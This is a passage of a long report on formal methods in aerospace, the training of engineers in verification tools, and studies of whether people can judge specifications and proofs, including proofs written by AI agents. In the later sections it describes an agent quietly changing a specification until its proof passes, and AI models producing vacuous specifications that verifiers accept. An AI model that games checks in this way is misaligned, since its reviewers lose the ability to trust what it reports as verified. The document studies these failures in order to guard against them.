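| Activity | What the firm must show | In the spending service |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has a proof, and every assumption has a justification | Somebody checks that no other code writes to `spent` |
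| Complete | The requirements give an output for every input, and conditions for every output | They say what happens to a request that is too large as well as one that fits |
| Dataflow | Outputs depend only on the inputs the design names | Approval does not depend on who is asking, unless the design says so |
| Extraneous | No code lacks a requirement | A reviewer looks for code that can never run |

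The "complete" check would catch a contract that omits refusals, but not one that omits a second account. Moy and Ledinot say formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. They add that errors in software already in service tend to be in the requirements, not the code. DO-333 therefore reduces the cost of a check the industry already does well and leaves most validation to people.

Proof also brings extra work. Most functional proofs concern source code, but an aircraft runs compiled code, so the firm must show that the compiler preserved the proven properties. The firm must also qualify the verifier by showing that it gives the expected results on a representative set of cases.

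### Proof and automatic analysis at Airbus

Airbus began replacing some unit tests with formal proofs in 2002, before the new standard came out. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes the technique, which is called unit proof. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements for a function as preconditions and postconditions. An engineer then writes the function in C, and a verifier called Caveat tries to prove that the code meets those conditions. If Caveat cannot finish a proof automatically, the engineer can guide it by hand.

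Airbus has used unit proof on parts of the critical software for the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. Moy and Ledinot report, without giving a figure, that it takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra checks on compiled code, in particular because it makes maintenance easier. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) says that Airbus has published no financial estimates, and cites industry surveys for typical savings of 30–50%, a range that may be right but does not come from measuring unit proof at Airbus.

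Unit proof checks one function at a time. If one function returns a distance in feet and its caller treats it as metres, both can meet their own requirements while the program still produces a wrong result. In 2009 Souyris and colleagues knew of no cost-effective way to prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements. Airbus was working on proofs about small groups of functions, keeping them small so that most proofs would remain automatic. It also still needed to test software on real hardware, partly because a new aircraft often has new hardware and these tests help find its defects.

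Another tool, Astrée, analyses whole programs and needs no contracts. It looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. Like SLAM, it analyses a simplified version of the program that allows everything the real one could do, so it can prove the absence of such errors but may raise false alarms.

Astrée's developers reduced false alarms by specialising it for one family of control programs, whose code is generated from graphical models. It gave almost no false alarms on those programs, and it could analyse 500,000 lines quickly enough for an industrial schedule. An engineer at Airbus would have found Astrée easy to use because experts had already adapted it to the kind of program the engineer was writing. In 2009 Airbus was still validating it for future projects.

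Engineers at Dassault Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, had to show that abnormal inputs could not break assumptions inside the flight-control software. Checking this by hand took about a person-month for every release. From 2004 the company experimented with proving the assumptions instead. An automatic analysis of value ranges proved about 85% of them, and a verifier proved the rest.

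An expert in the analysis, working with an expert on the flight-control model, needed about a person-month to set this up. The people who normally checked the model could then rerun the analysis themselves, which saved about a person-month per release. Dassault therefore broke even on the first release and had a net saving from the second. A large change to the algorithms could require the analysis expert's help again, which would reduce the saving.

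### Checking the diagrams engineers already draw

Rockwell Collins learned the value of familiar notation after starting with an unfamiliar one. In 1993 and 1994 it worked with SRI International, a research institute, to verify part of a processor called AAMP5 in the proof assistant PVS. The team described the processor in PVS by hand, separately from the engineers' own design. Miller reports in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that verification took 308 hours per instruction for AAMP5 and about 38 for a second processor, AAMP-FV. The second design was simpler, the team could reuse earlier work, and the designers now knew enough to write the PVS descriptions themselves.

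That drop exaggerates how much easier the proofs became. The first figure includes the time spent describing 108 instructions, but it is averaged over only the 11 that Rockwell Collins proved. The AAMP5 proofs alone took about 73 hours per instruction, compared with at most 38 for AAMP-FV, so proof time per instruction fell by about half. Much of the remaining saving came from the descriptions. Miller concluded that designers can master the tools more easily than verification experts can master a complicated product.

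The company then tried model checking on its engineers' Simulink designs. Simulink is a graphical language in which engineers describe control logic by connecting blocks, then run the design and generate code from it. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built software that translates Simulink designs into the input language of NuSMV, a model checker. This spares engineers the work that TLA+ users have to do of writing a second model and keeping it consistent with the first.

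The largest success was the Window Manager for a cockpit display system. It sends each kind of flight information to the right screen, and if a component fails, it determines which information matters most and where to show it. A property might require that airspeed always appear on at least one working screen. The project checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions of the design.

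At first, someone had to do part of each translation by hand. Once the translation was automatic and took only minutes, Miller says, the developers gladly ran the model checker themselves. They decided which properties to check and worked out what each counterexample meant. By the end, they were checking the properties after every design change. This is some of the best evidence that usability affects adoption, because the engineers, the product and the safety rules stayed the same while the tool became easier to use. But the tool had also been finding real errors, which helped win the developers' trust, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

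Model checking suited the Window Manager because its design contained only true-or-false values and choices from short lists. Miller says every system the company examined had large parts like this, and that engineers could learn to check them with a couple of days' training and continued mentoring. Flight-control calculations were much harder. For one unmanned aircraft, the team had to replace floating-point numbers with less precise ones, so the checker could find errors but not prove there were none. The team found five errors, but Miller thought ordinary developers would probably not have time to learn the methods it used.

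Rockwell Collins also compared model checking with testing on logic from a Lockheed Martin unmanned aircraft. One team found 12 errors with a model checker, and a separate team found none by testing. Lockheed Martin rated none of the 12 as serious enough to affect flight safety, and three involved requirements that the current release did not yet implement. The testers did not attempt a full test programme, and published accounts disagree about which team spent more time. The study shows that model checking finds errors that a modest amount of testing misses, but it is weak evidence about how much effort each method takes.

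By 2019 Collins Aerospace had learned to be careful about what it called formal methods, as well as about the notation. A slide in its *Injecting Formal Methods into the Mainstream* (2019) lists "code words" for them, such as "model based engineering" and "qualified tools". Newcombe had similarly presented TLA+ at Amazon as a way of debugging designs.

### PROVERS and engineers without proof expertise

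The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has paid for much of this research. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme applied formal methods to military systems, and DARPA's *Show Us the Proof* (2023) credits it with showing that these methods could secure such systems effectively. It was still unclear who would maintain the proofs after the researchers left.

A successor programme called PROVERS addresses that question. DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems* says the programme aims to make formal methods accessible to ordinary software developers and systems engineers with little disruption to their work. It lasts 42 months and includes a team of attackers and a separate research centre to measure results.

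BAE Systems looked for tools that its engineers would accept for an existing C++ system used in electronic warfare. Li, Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* that the engineers had little interest in any tool that required a new specification or annotation language. The researchers therefore left proof assistants out of their survey, but tried two annotation tools to see how much work they required.

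In one of the tools, Frama-Clang, a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9 needed seven lines of annotation to prove only that the answer was greater than 0, although it is always 45. Several of those lines helped prove that the loop would stop, which even a novice programmer can see. The engineers were used to thinking in test cases and found it strange to list which parts of memory a function might change.

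The BAE engineers also had less to start from than those at Airbus. Their documented requirements described the whole system, and they could not translate any of them directly into a contract for a single function. At Airbus, certification supplied much of the specification as well as the motive, because engineers were already writing low-level requirements for each function to satisfy DO-178. Unit proof mainly changed the language in which they wrote those requirements.

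The BAE engineers found automatic tools more appealing, but these produced over 160,000 warnings. The vast majority came from IKOS, which uses the same general technique as Astrée, and about 40,000 concerned library code. The tools' results also differed. On a small file with several known bugs, Infer reported nothing, while IKOS gave 17 warnings but missed a memory leak. Astrée produced almost no false alarms at Airbus, in large part because experts had specialised it, and nobody had specialised the tools for BAE's code. However, Li and colleagues report one team's experience, not a formal user study.

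DARPA (2025) credits the progress of formal methods partly to a decision to write code and proof together instead of verifying existing code. BAE was trying to verify existing code, which is harder.

### AI agents in the Collins toolchain

Collins Aerospace leads a PROVERS team that builds software on seL4, a verified operating system component. Engineers describe a system in SysML, a standard modelling notation, and attach contracts to its components. The tools then generate code and check it against the contracts. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports a first integration of seL4 into RapidEdge, its mission software for autonomous aircraft.

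The team has also tested whether an AI agent can write the contracts. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using the requirements for an isolette, an incubator for newborn babies. OpenAI's coding agent Codex first worked from the requirements without special guidance. After 33 minutes and about 19 million input tokens, it had completed none of the contract tasks.

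The researchers then gave the agent rules for turning English into contracts. One rule covers sentences that require memory. For example, a requirement that the heater setting "shall not be changed" while the temperature is within the desired range needs a contract with a variable that stores the previous setting. Another rule ties each contract to the page of the requirements it came from, so a reviewer can compare them. When a check fails, the agent receives the verifier's report and tries a limited number of repairs.

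With the rules, the agent produced more than 40 contracts and completed every task. In a second experiment, it wrote the application code, repaired about 17 type errors, and passed all the checks in under 20 minutes. A person only had to give high-level approval.

Those 20 minutes do not include the time the researchers spent developing the rules, which they extracted from a requirement and a contract they had already verified, then refined with feedback from the verifier and, where necessary, human guidance. Tahat and colleagues don't say how long this took, or whether an engineer without their expertise could do it. The isolette was both the first example for the rules and the benchmark, which makes success easier than on a new product. The demonstration videos also show GPT-5.1 before the rules and GPT-5.2 after them, so the newer model may account for some of the improvement. The team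 planned to try a different system next.

The agents are now moving closer to real products. In the seL4 Summit abstracts (2026), John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes agents that write models, contracts and code with the Collins tools. He specifies when people step in to design, state properties and audit the results. Under PROVERS, ordinary engineers may therefore judge contracts more often than they write them.

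### Certification credit, notation and specialists

Another Rockwell Collins project helps separate the possible causes of success. The AAMP7G processor can handle data at different levels of secrecy and must keep them apart. Specialists proved the separation in ACL2, a theorem prover that product engineers do not normally use. Reviewers working with the US National Security Agency compared the formal model with the processor's microcode line by line, and the certification authorities reran the proof themselves. The processor received its security certificate in 2005. Miller thought this was probably the company's most expensive verification and one of its most important, because several later products depended on it.

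| Project | Credit towards certification | Notation | Specialists' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus unit proof | Yes | The verifier's own language | Introduced the tool to development teams |
| Dassault robustness proofs | Experimental use | Assertions on the engineers' model | Set up the analysis and return after large changes |
| Window Manager | None reported | Simulink | Built the translator and mentored engineers |
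| AAMP7G | Yes | ACL2 | Wrote the model and the proof |

Certification credit made the unfamiliar notation worth the trouble at Airbus and on the AAMP7G. Familiar notation seems to have been enough for the Window Manager, where model checking found errors early and saved rework. All four projects had specialists, though some lacked certification credit and some lacked familiar notation. The specialists' work had the most lasting benefit when they built something other engineers could reuse, such as the Simulink translator or Dassault's analysis. CN, the other annotation tool that Li and colleagues tried, shows how much expertise still matters. BAE's engineers thought an annotation language like CN's would take too long to learn, while specialists at Galois used CN to verify an existing network driver for a deployed system on a tight schedule and budget.

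Companies will not pay for such specialists if regulators give them no credit for the result. At the seL4 Summit, Cofer joined a panel on this deadlock: nobody invests in formal methods without a market, the market does not grow unless authorities require them, and authorities will not require methods that still lack mature tools and enough qualified people. June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation has tried to break the deadlock by getting formal verification into Europe's draft security standard for operating systems. Before that change, the maker of a verified system would also have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan of its source code for memory errors.

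## Whether training closes the gap

Aerospace firms have trouble finding people qualified in formal methods, but they and other companies could train the engineers they already have. How long this takes depends mostly on what the engineers need to do. Engineers have learned to check a design with TLA+ in days or weeks, whereas learning to prove code correct usually takes months. More exact estimates are hard to make because people who run courses seldom test what learners can do at the end and rarely find out later whether learners still use the method.

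### Short courses for engineers

The Amazon engineers who learned TLA+ in two to three weeks had a system to check and time to experiment. At Microsoft, Markus Kuppe teaches a two-day TLA+ class. He had taught it more than 25 times to over 300 engineers, few of whom had any experience with formal methods, according to a chapter in *Formal Methods Teaching*, edited by Dubois and San Pietro (2023).

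The engineers model a ring of computers that pass a token around to find out whether all of them have finished their work. Partway through, they model a logic puzzle from a *Die Hard* film on their own, with an instructor available to help. Kuppe plants bugs for the model checker to find. The checker misses one of them with three computers and finds it only with four, which gives engineers a reason to distrust a clean result from a small model. Kuppe also used to derive the theory of fairness, which covers assumptions like "a system will not put off a possible step forever", but found that two days were too short for it.

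Some time after the class, Kuppe asked more than 200 students whether TLA+ had already been useful in their jobs. Of the 94 who replied, 47 said yes and 47 said no. Since the others didn't answer, the share of all the students who found it useful could be from about a quarter to about three quarters. Even a quarter would be a good result for a two-day class. But an engineer who found TLA+ useful once may not still be using it, and Kuppe did not measure what the students had learned.

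Other reports of quick learning come from people who already like TLA+. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+* quotes a Microsoft manager whose team modelled a data structure only for practice. The model checker found a real fault in code that the team trusted and that had passed careful review and days of stress testing. An engineer at Dropbox said that understanding the protocol took longer than learning TLA+. Lamport created TLA+ and collected these stories because they were successes, so they show that fast learning is possible but not how common it is. Lusignan's *What can you do with a few days?* argues from five days of workshops at the security company CrowdStrike that formal methods take much less time than people expect. Wayne sells workshops of one to three days and offers follow-up assessments, which would be good evidence if enough clients agreed to share the results.

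### Courses in proof

NASA's Langley Research Center taught the proof assistant PVS to groups of 12 to 16 professionals in 1995, 1997, 1998 and 2001, or at most 64 people in total. They came from universities and from companies such as Rockwell Collins and Honeywell. NASA later offered a free four-day class that alternated lectures with exercises (NASA, 2012). NASA's César Muñoz was still teaching PVS in May 2026, in the summer-school lectures *Developing and Proving Algorithms with PVS* (Muñoz, 2026).

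NASA's overview does not include what attendees did after the classes. It reports that Rockwell Collins had four engineers skilled in formal methods after the joint project on the AAMP5 processor, and hired a full-time expert in 1996. Those engineers had worked beside specialists on a real product, so their progress is weak evidence of what a short class can do.

The French company CLEARSY assumes that learners need much longer. It teaches the B method, in which engineers turn a specification into code through a series of proved steps. Thierry Lecomte, who has taught the method for many years, describes three courses of four days each. Trainees practise intensively for at least a month after the first course and for several months after the second. Lecomte finds it fairly easy to explain how to model a system, but much harder to teach people why the tool has failed to prove something. The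 engineer has to decide whether the model is wrong or the tool has reached its limit, a problem Dafny's users also described.

Lecomte also doubts that everyone can learn this. In a typical class, some people understand what they are doing and why, some follow the instructions, and others copy their neighbours. CLEARSY now tests recruits to see which group they belong to. This is a teacher's impression, and it may partly reflect how hard the B method is to teach. But Somsak Vanit-Anunchai saw something similar in workshops in Thailand. Children who had never programmed quickly learned to build and change graphical models of puzzles, but only the high-school students could follow an analysis of all the states a model could reach.

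### A language that grows with the student

Teachers at Brown University have a whole semester, and they have changed both the lessons and the tool. They used to teach Alloy, the language Newcombe tried at Amazon before choosing TLA+. *Logic for Systems* (Krishnamurthi and Nelson, 2025) describes their approach, which starts from what students know about programming and introduces applications before theory.

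In Alloy, `p.father` means the father of `p`, much as it would in ordinary code. Alloy also accepts `father.p`, which means everyone whose father is `p`, so a beginner who reverses the order may get a strange result instead of an error. *Forge* (Nelson, Greenman and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of Alloy with three levels. The first allows only `p.father`, and its error messages mention only ideas that students have already met. The second adds sets and relations, and the third adds statements about time.

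The course requires only an introductory programming course, though most students had taken more. It had 92 students in 2022 and 64 in 2023. Students chose their own project subjects, including an online payment system, how an operating system manages memory, and the ownership rules of the programming language Rust. In 2023, 23 of the 32 midterm projects used the simplest level. Of the 26 final projects, 21 used one of the two fuller levels, and three more used an SMT solver.

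Finished models are better evidence than satisfaction scores, and they suggest that students can do useful modelling within a semester. But these students attended a selective university and had staff to help them, and nobody compared them with a similar class using Alloy. They still had trouble with some of the logic. Many disliked that the second level treats one person as a set with one member, and some misread statements about time because of habits from programming.

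Students were also less inclined to state general properties than to write examples. Forge lets them assert that one condition is necessary or sufficient for another. Students did this when homework required it, but hardly any did in their own projects. Nelson and colleagues blame the clumsy notation, and some groups may have written similar checks in a more flexible form. Nelson and colleagues believe that modelling makes people better engineers in general, but acknowledge having no rigorous evidence and suggest following students into later courses.

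| Programme | Length | Background | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's TLA+ class | Two days | Mostly software engineers | Half of those who replied had found it useful at work |
| NASA's PVS class | Four days in 2012 | Engineering, in earlier classes | None on later use |
| CLEARSY's B courses | Twelve days, with months of practice between | Computing and school mathematics | Teacher's observations |
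| Brown's Forge course | One semester | One programming course | Students' projects, but no data on later use |

### Twenty-two programmers and a clock

In *Towards A Broader Acceptance Of Formal Verification Tools*, Khazeev, Mazzara and colleagues (2019) measured how far people get in program proof with very little teaching. The participants were 22 master's students at Innopolis University in Russia. Their degree required at least three years of industrial experience, and an earlier course had introduced them to two other formal methods. They attended a lecture on AutoProof, an automated verifier for the language Eiffel, and then each tried two ungraded exercises at home.

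The most popular exercises were a clock and a linear search, which looks through a list from the beginning. The students received working code and had to write the annotations. Eleven of the 17 who tried the clock succeeded, as did ten of the 19 who tried the linear search. Across all the exercises, 24 of 44 attempts succeeded. A successful proof of the clock took three hours on average, but one student finished in 19 minutes and another took ten and a half hours. Students who were stuck could look at the solutions online, so the success rate may overstate how many could have finished without help.

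Khazeev and colleagues counted the problems that students could not overcome:

| What the student had to write | Times it blocked someone |
|---|---|
| Loop invariant | 9 |
| Postcondition | 7 |
| Which data a function may change | 7 |
| Mathematical description of an object's contents | 7 |
| Precondition | 2 |
| When an object's invariant must hold | 1 |

Some students specified how adding a second changes a clock's seconds and minutes but forgot the hours, so their specification would let the clock jump from 3:00:00 to 9:00:01. This missing postcondition could look harmless because AutoProof still verified the clock's code, but the tool could not then verify another program that relied on the clock.

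Other failures came from the tool. Students found AutoProof's messages unclear, and a function with a self-contradictory precondition could pass vacuously because no call could ever satisfy it. Better teaching might help students spot such a precondition, but AutoProof could also warn them.

Khazeev and colleagues conclude that students should learn logic before they use a verifier. They quote a student who saw no difference between "if the result is 0, the value is missing" and "if the value is missing, the result is 0" as rules for a search function that should return 0 when a value is missing. A function that always returned 3 would satisfy only the first rule, and one that always returned 0 would satisfy only the second. Someone who can't tell these rules apart can't check a specification, whether they wrote it or someone else did.

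The study did not compare students who knew logic with students who didn't, so it cannot show how much a logic course would have helped. Teachers disagree about how much mathematics students need. Laufer lists weak mathematics among the main obstacles to teaching formal methods more widely. *Rooting Formal Methods within Higher Education Curricula for Computer Science* (2020) calls the belief that students need a profound mathematical background a prejudice, arguing that the notations are usually smaller than programming languages and that a student can run a tool without any mathematics. Both views fit the evidence from Innopolis if the mathematics needed is modest. The students did not need advanced theory to specify a clock, but they did need to understand "if" precisely, and induction well enough to find a loop invariant.

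Some also doubted that the effort was worthwhile. Khazeev and colleagues suggest having students look for bugs by hand first, so that they can see how much work the verifier saves them.

### Starting in a browser

The Delft students learning Agda complained more about the software than about the theory. A teacher can remove one of their complaints by running the tool on a server, which is why Kuppe's class uses an online editor. People can also try Lean in a browser through the *Natural Number Game*, in which they prove basic facts of arithmetic one at a time. However, the game supplies every statement, so players don't practise deciding what to prove.

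*ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) presents a website that runs five proof assistants, including Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. The site has ten matching examples for each, so a learner can compare the same sorting program in all five. An AI assistant can explain the code or propose changes, which the user must review. In one example, the AI assistant explains why a sorting function must preserve the number of times each item appears as well as put the items in order.

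ProofStudio removes the installation step but still shows each proof assistant's own error messages, which the Delft students rated among the worst obstacles. Learners also have to understand what a successful check means. The "Check" button accepts files whose proofs contain gaps marked to be filled in later, so a file can pass with its main theorem still unproved.

No one has systematically evaluated ProofStudio yet, though one doctoral student has been using it informally to learn Lean. Its default set-up supports only four simultaneous sessions. Nagashima proposes a study in which learners would inspect a specification, explain an intermediate goal and fill a gap in a proof while researchers record their time and errors. These measurements would be more informative than asking learners whether they enjoyed the experience.

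### Training for AI safety

Several programmes now introduce people interested in AI safety to formal methods. In *Apply to Mentor Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship by May 5th* (2026), Apart Research and Atlas Computing advertised part-time research from June to September 2026. Fellows would work in small teams under a mentor on problems such as writing specifications, validating them and making them withstand attack. Tegmark's stream on provably safe AI at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, lists projects such as using language models to formalise proofs in Lean or Coq.

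A weekend hackathon in May 2026 covered the same topics as the fellowship. *The Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon*, the event page for its Montréal branch, listed one track on extracting specifications from documents and old code and another on validating those specifications. The page showed four people going, though more may have joined later. Total participant numbers for the hackathon and the fellowship are hard to find, as is any account of what participants did next.

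In one project listed by Apart Research (2026), a team tested whether an AI model proves more Dafny programs when a second model comments on its failures. With a second model of the same ability, the share of 50 tasks solved within two attempts rose from 66% to 72%, a difference of three tasks. Of the 42 tasks solved both with and without the comments, nine took fewer attempts with them and six took more, a difference that could easily be chance. The project summary shows that a small team can run an experiment with a verifier, but not whether its members learned to write specifications themselves.

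These programmes are also small compared with the demand they are meant to meet. The *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2026), a ten-week programme outside AI safety, planned to place seven students with existing research teams. Rockwell Collins gained its four skilled engineers in a similar way, but training thousands of software developers under such close supervision would be expensive.

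### What to teach when AI writes the proofs

AI agents can now do much of the work that stopped the students at Innopolis. Preconditions and postconditions caused nine of the 33 blockers, and the other 24 mostly concerned the proof or AutoProof's own method. Claude has since found many loop invariants for Wesselink and colleagues' Dafny proofs. Engineers will also need to memorise fewer proof commands. That could free much teaching time, since courses spend a lot of it on the peculiarities of proof assistants, according to *A Teaching Language for Specification*, a talk at the 2024 ICFP conference.

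An agent can draft a postcondition too, but someone who knows what the clock is for has to notice that the hours are missing. A person has to decide which data a function may change, including whether a payment function may alter another customer's balance. Engineers also have to check the assumptions behind a result, such as how many simultaneous requests a model covered and whether other code can write to the total.

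Teachers should be careful about dropping proof altogether, because people often discover that a specification is wrong by trying to prove it, as Shi and colleagues saw. If an agent does all the proving and adjusts the statement until the proof passes, without saying so, the engineer may never learn of the problem. Doing a few small proofs by hand would at least show learners what such a problem looks like.

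Courses could also test this skill directly. Kuppe already plants bugs in models, and a teacher could do the same with specifications by giving learners finished proofs, some of which prove the wrong property, and counting how many of those they catch.

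## Whether engineers can judge what has been proved

Suppose an AI agent has written a proof about the spending service described earlier, and an engineer has to decide whether to rely on it. A machine has checked the proof, but the engineer still has to read the rule that the agent proved:

`for every approved request, the total it read + its amount ≤ 100`

This rule looks like the spending limit, but the original faulty code also satisfies it. When two requests for 30 arrive together, each reads a total of 60, and 60 plus 30 is 90, so the rule holds for both. The service then pays out both requests, which brings the total to 120. The rule covers only the total each request read, but the company cares about the actual total.

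Researchers have tested whether people notice this kind of problem. Most participants were students or online volunteers, so the results are only a rough guide to how well working engineers would notice it.

### Reading and writing "always"

Engineers often describe how a system should behave over time in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. `always(p)` means that `p` holds now and in every later state. `eventually(p)` means that `p` holds now or in some later state. A formula without such an operator applies only to the first state. For example, if a service starts with a total of 60, `spent ≤ 100` is true in LTL even if spending later exceeds 100. To apply the limit to every state, engineers have to write `always(spent ≤ 100)`. Some tools let them declare a rule as an invariant, which adds the `always` automatically.

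Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying such errors after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk and neither the speaker nor the audience seemed to notice. They collected common errors from a class of 90 students, then tested three other groups:

| Group | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
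|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out an "always", but readers sometimes mistakenly added one. One formula meant "if the red light is on at the start, it is on three steps later". Four of the researchers and four of the 11 students read it as a rule that applied at every moment. Adding an "always" is especially worrying when someone is reviewing an agent's work, because it makes a guarantee look stronger than it is.

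People also misread "until". In LTL, `p until q` requires `q` to happen eventually, and about half of the 57 students missed this. Those students might not realise that `reserved until paid` rules out a service that holds the money forever.

The table gives some reason for optimism about AI, because people made about half as many errors reading formulas as writing them, and agents can now do much of the writing. But the formulas were short and mostly about three coloured lights. Translating a formula into English is also easier than deciding whether it rules out everything it should, so an engineer could translate the rule at the start of this section correctly and still approve it by mistake.

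### Working out what a specification allows

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people could judge what a specification guarantees. Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw the starting position in a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's moves, written in a temporal logic with explicit times. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether it allowed a losing plan, or whether no plan could meet it.

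Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. For a safety rule, this is the more serious mistake, because the reviewer approves something that permits harm.

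People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence. Overall, people were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so asking reviewers how sure they are would reveal little about whether they are right.

Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats. This result is a problem for Kleppmann's hope that AI can help by translating specifications into ordinary language. An English version tells readers what the symbols mean, but they still have to work out which plans the rules allow.

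Most participants had only brief instruction, and a board game is unlike a payment system that an engineer has worked on for years. Engineers may do better on their own systems, but researchers have seldom checked. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as easy for people to interpret, and none had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

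### Learning from counterexamples

Counterexamples should be easier to understand than formulas, because they show particular events. But people can fix the example they see without fixing the underlying fault.

Danas, Nelson and colleagues, in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, saw this happen in a university course that used Alloy. The students had modelled a scheme for recycling computer memory, which frees an object once nothing refers to it. The scheme never frees objects that refer to one another in a circle. Students looked at counterexamples and then had to write a rule banning all such circles. One group saw only the smallest counterexamples and another saw only the largest:

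| | Smallest counterexamples | Largest counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 35 | 25 |
| Switched back to Alloy's usual output | 28 | 10 |
| Remained | 7 | 15 |
| Banned circles of every size | 3 | 2 |
| Banned only objects that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |

So many students switched that the study cannot show which kind of counterexample works better. Still, of the 22 who remained, eight banned only the simplest kind of circle. An engineer could make the same mistake with the spending service. After seeing two requests for 30 break the limit, the engineer might block identical requests that arrive together, but requests for 25 and 30 would still bring the total to 115.

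Danas and colleagues also tested two ways of highlighting the parts of a specification that explain a result. An unsat core is a set of statements that cannot all be true together. Provenance highlights only the statements that explain one feature of one example. Of the 28 students who saw an unsat core, 22 chose the right repair to a faulty specification, compared with 23 of the 35 who saw provenance. Six students in the provenance group and none in the unsat-core group chose a repair that broke an earlier definition in the exercise. One student in the unsat-core group chose a different wrong repair. The extra highlighting may have reminded the unsat-core group of what else a repair could affect.

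Online workers read rules in English and had to say which one forbade a certain situation. They did better with provenance than with an unsat core. On one puzzle, 54% were right with provenance and 18% with an unsat core, and on another the figures were 73% and 43%. But these workers only had to find a rule, while the students had to repair one, so a tool may need to offer both kinds of highlighting. When provenance highlighted a single rule, 46% of the workers still chose a different one, even after people who did poorly in training were excluded.

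Sullivan (2023), in *Live Programming for Finite Model Finders*, thinks Alloy's examples are too far removed from the statements that produce them. Sullivan's remedy is an editor where users write statements and explore examples at the same time, so they can see what each change does.

At Bosch, Kaleeswaran and colleagues built a tool that explains counterexamples to engineers. When the requirements for a system's parts don't guarantee the requirement for the whole, a model checker returns a counterexample in the form of a long list of states. The tool identifies the components at fault, describes the conflict in terms of the engineers' own requirements, and highlights the relevant states and variables. Thirteen engineers who knew formal methods gave their opinions before and after using it, and most found the explanation clearer and quicker to understand than the raw output.

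There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The engineers were also judging their own understanding, which Siu and colleagues' participants did badly. A clear explanation helps only when the model checker has found a counterexample, and it would find none to the rule about what each request read, because the rule is true.

### Examples that break the rules

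Tools like Alloy usually show examples that a specification allows. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, tested whether people learn more if they also see examples that the specification forbids. They recruited 848 people online and, after removing those who weren't paying attention, had about 30 in each group. Participants studied 12 examples that followed hidden rules, such as which imaginary creatures may cook at a family dinner. They then judged whether eight new examples followed the rules.

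For some groups, the researchers replaced four of the 12 examples with labelled examples that broke a rule. On the dinner puzzle, the average score on the first test rose from 69% to 84%. On two other puzzles it rose from 69% to 77% and from 72% to 76%, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Showing several valid examples on screen at once made no difference.

The benefit may shrink as systems get more complicated. In the hardest puzzle, about homes, workplaces, roads and bike paths in a small town, 29 people who saw examples of both kinds did no better than guessing. Participants in all these puzzles had to infer the rules without seeing them, whereas an engineer reviewing a specification can look at the rules and the examples together.

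### Preconditions that nothing can satisfy

A specification can also pass because it contradicts itself. Suppose an agent writes these conditions for the payment step, and types `≥` in the last line where it should have typed `≤`:

- `a > 0`
- `spent + a ≤ 100`
- `spent ≥ 100`

If the total is already at least 100 and the amount is above 0, their sum must be more than 100, so no payment can meet all three preconditions. The solver therefore finds no values that meet the preconditions and break the postcondition, and the verifier accepts the proof. It would accept any postcondition, including "the new total is at most 100" and "the new total is 1,000".

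If the engineer also verifies the code that calls the payment step, the verifier will report that the caller cannot meet the preconditions. Otherwise, nobody gets a warning.

AI models can introduce such contradictions while appearing to translate faithfully. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark that asks models to translate mathematical steps, some of them false, into Lean. One false step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51; the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model wrote a theorem in which `x` had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

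Contradictions like these make a specification vacuous. As *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts, Beer and colleagues described vacuity in 2001, in formulas that pass because the situation they govern never arises. Commercial model checkers now routinely look for it. It turns up in specifications that people use:

- *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) reports a check of 207 properties of industrial control programs, two of which were vacuous. One of the two concerned a pair of pumps that should take turns, but the second pump never ran.
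- *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) found that 12 of 113 access-control clauses covered no request at all. One restricted "registered private receivers" in a system whose 16 private receivers were all unregistered.

A reader could easily approve the clause about private receivers because it follows the written policy closely. The reader would have to know who was in the system to see the problem.

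### How well AI writes specifications

In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, an older model than those Wesselink and colleagues used, follow another team's published method for writing Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the model's 1,640 attempts at a set of short programming tasks, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that mentioned a definition from the specification. The 1.9% figure is alarming, but it needs careful interpretation.

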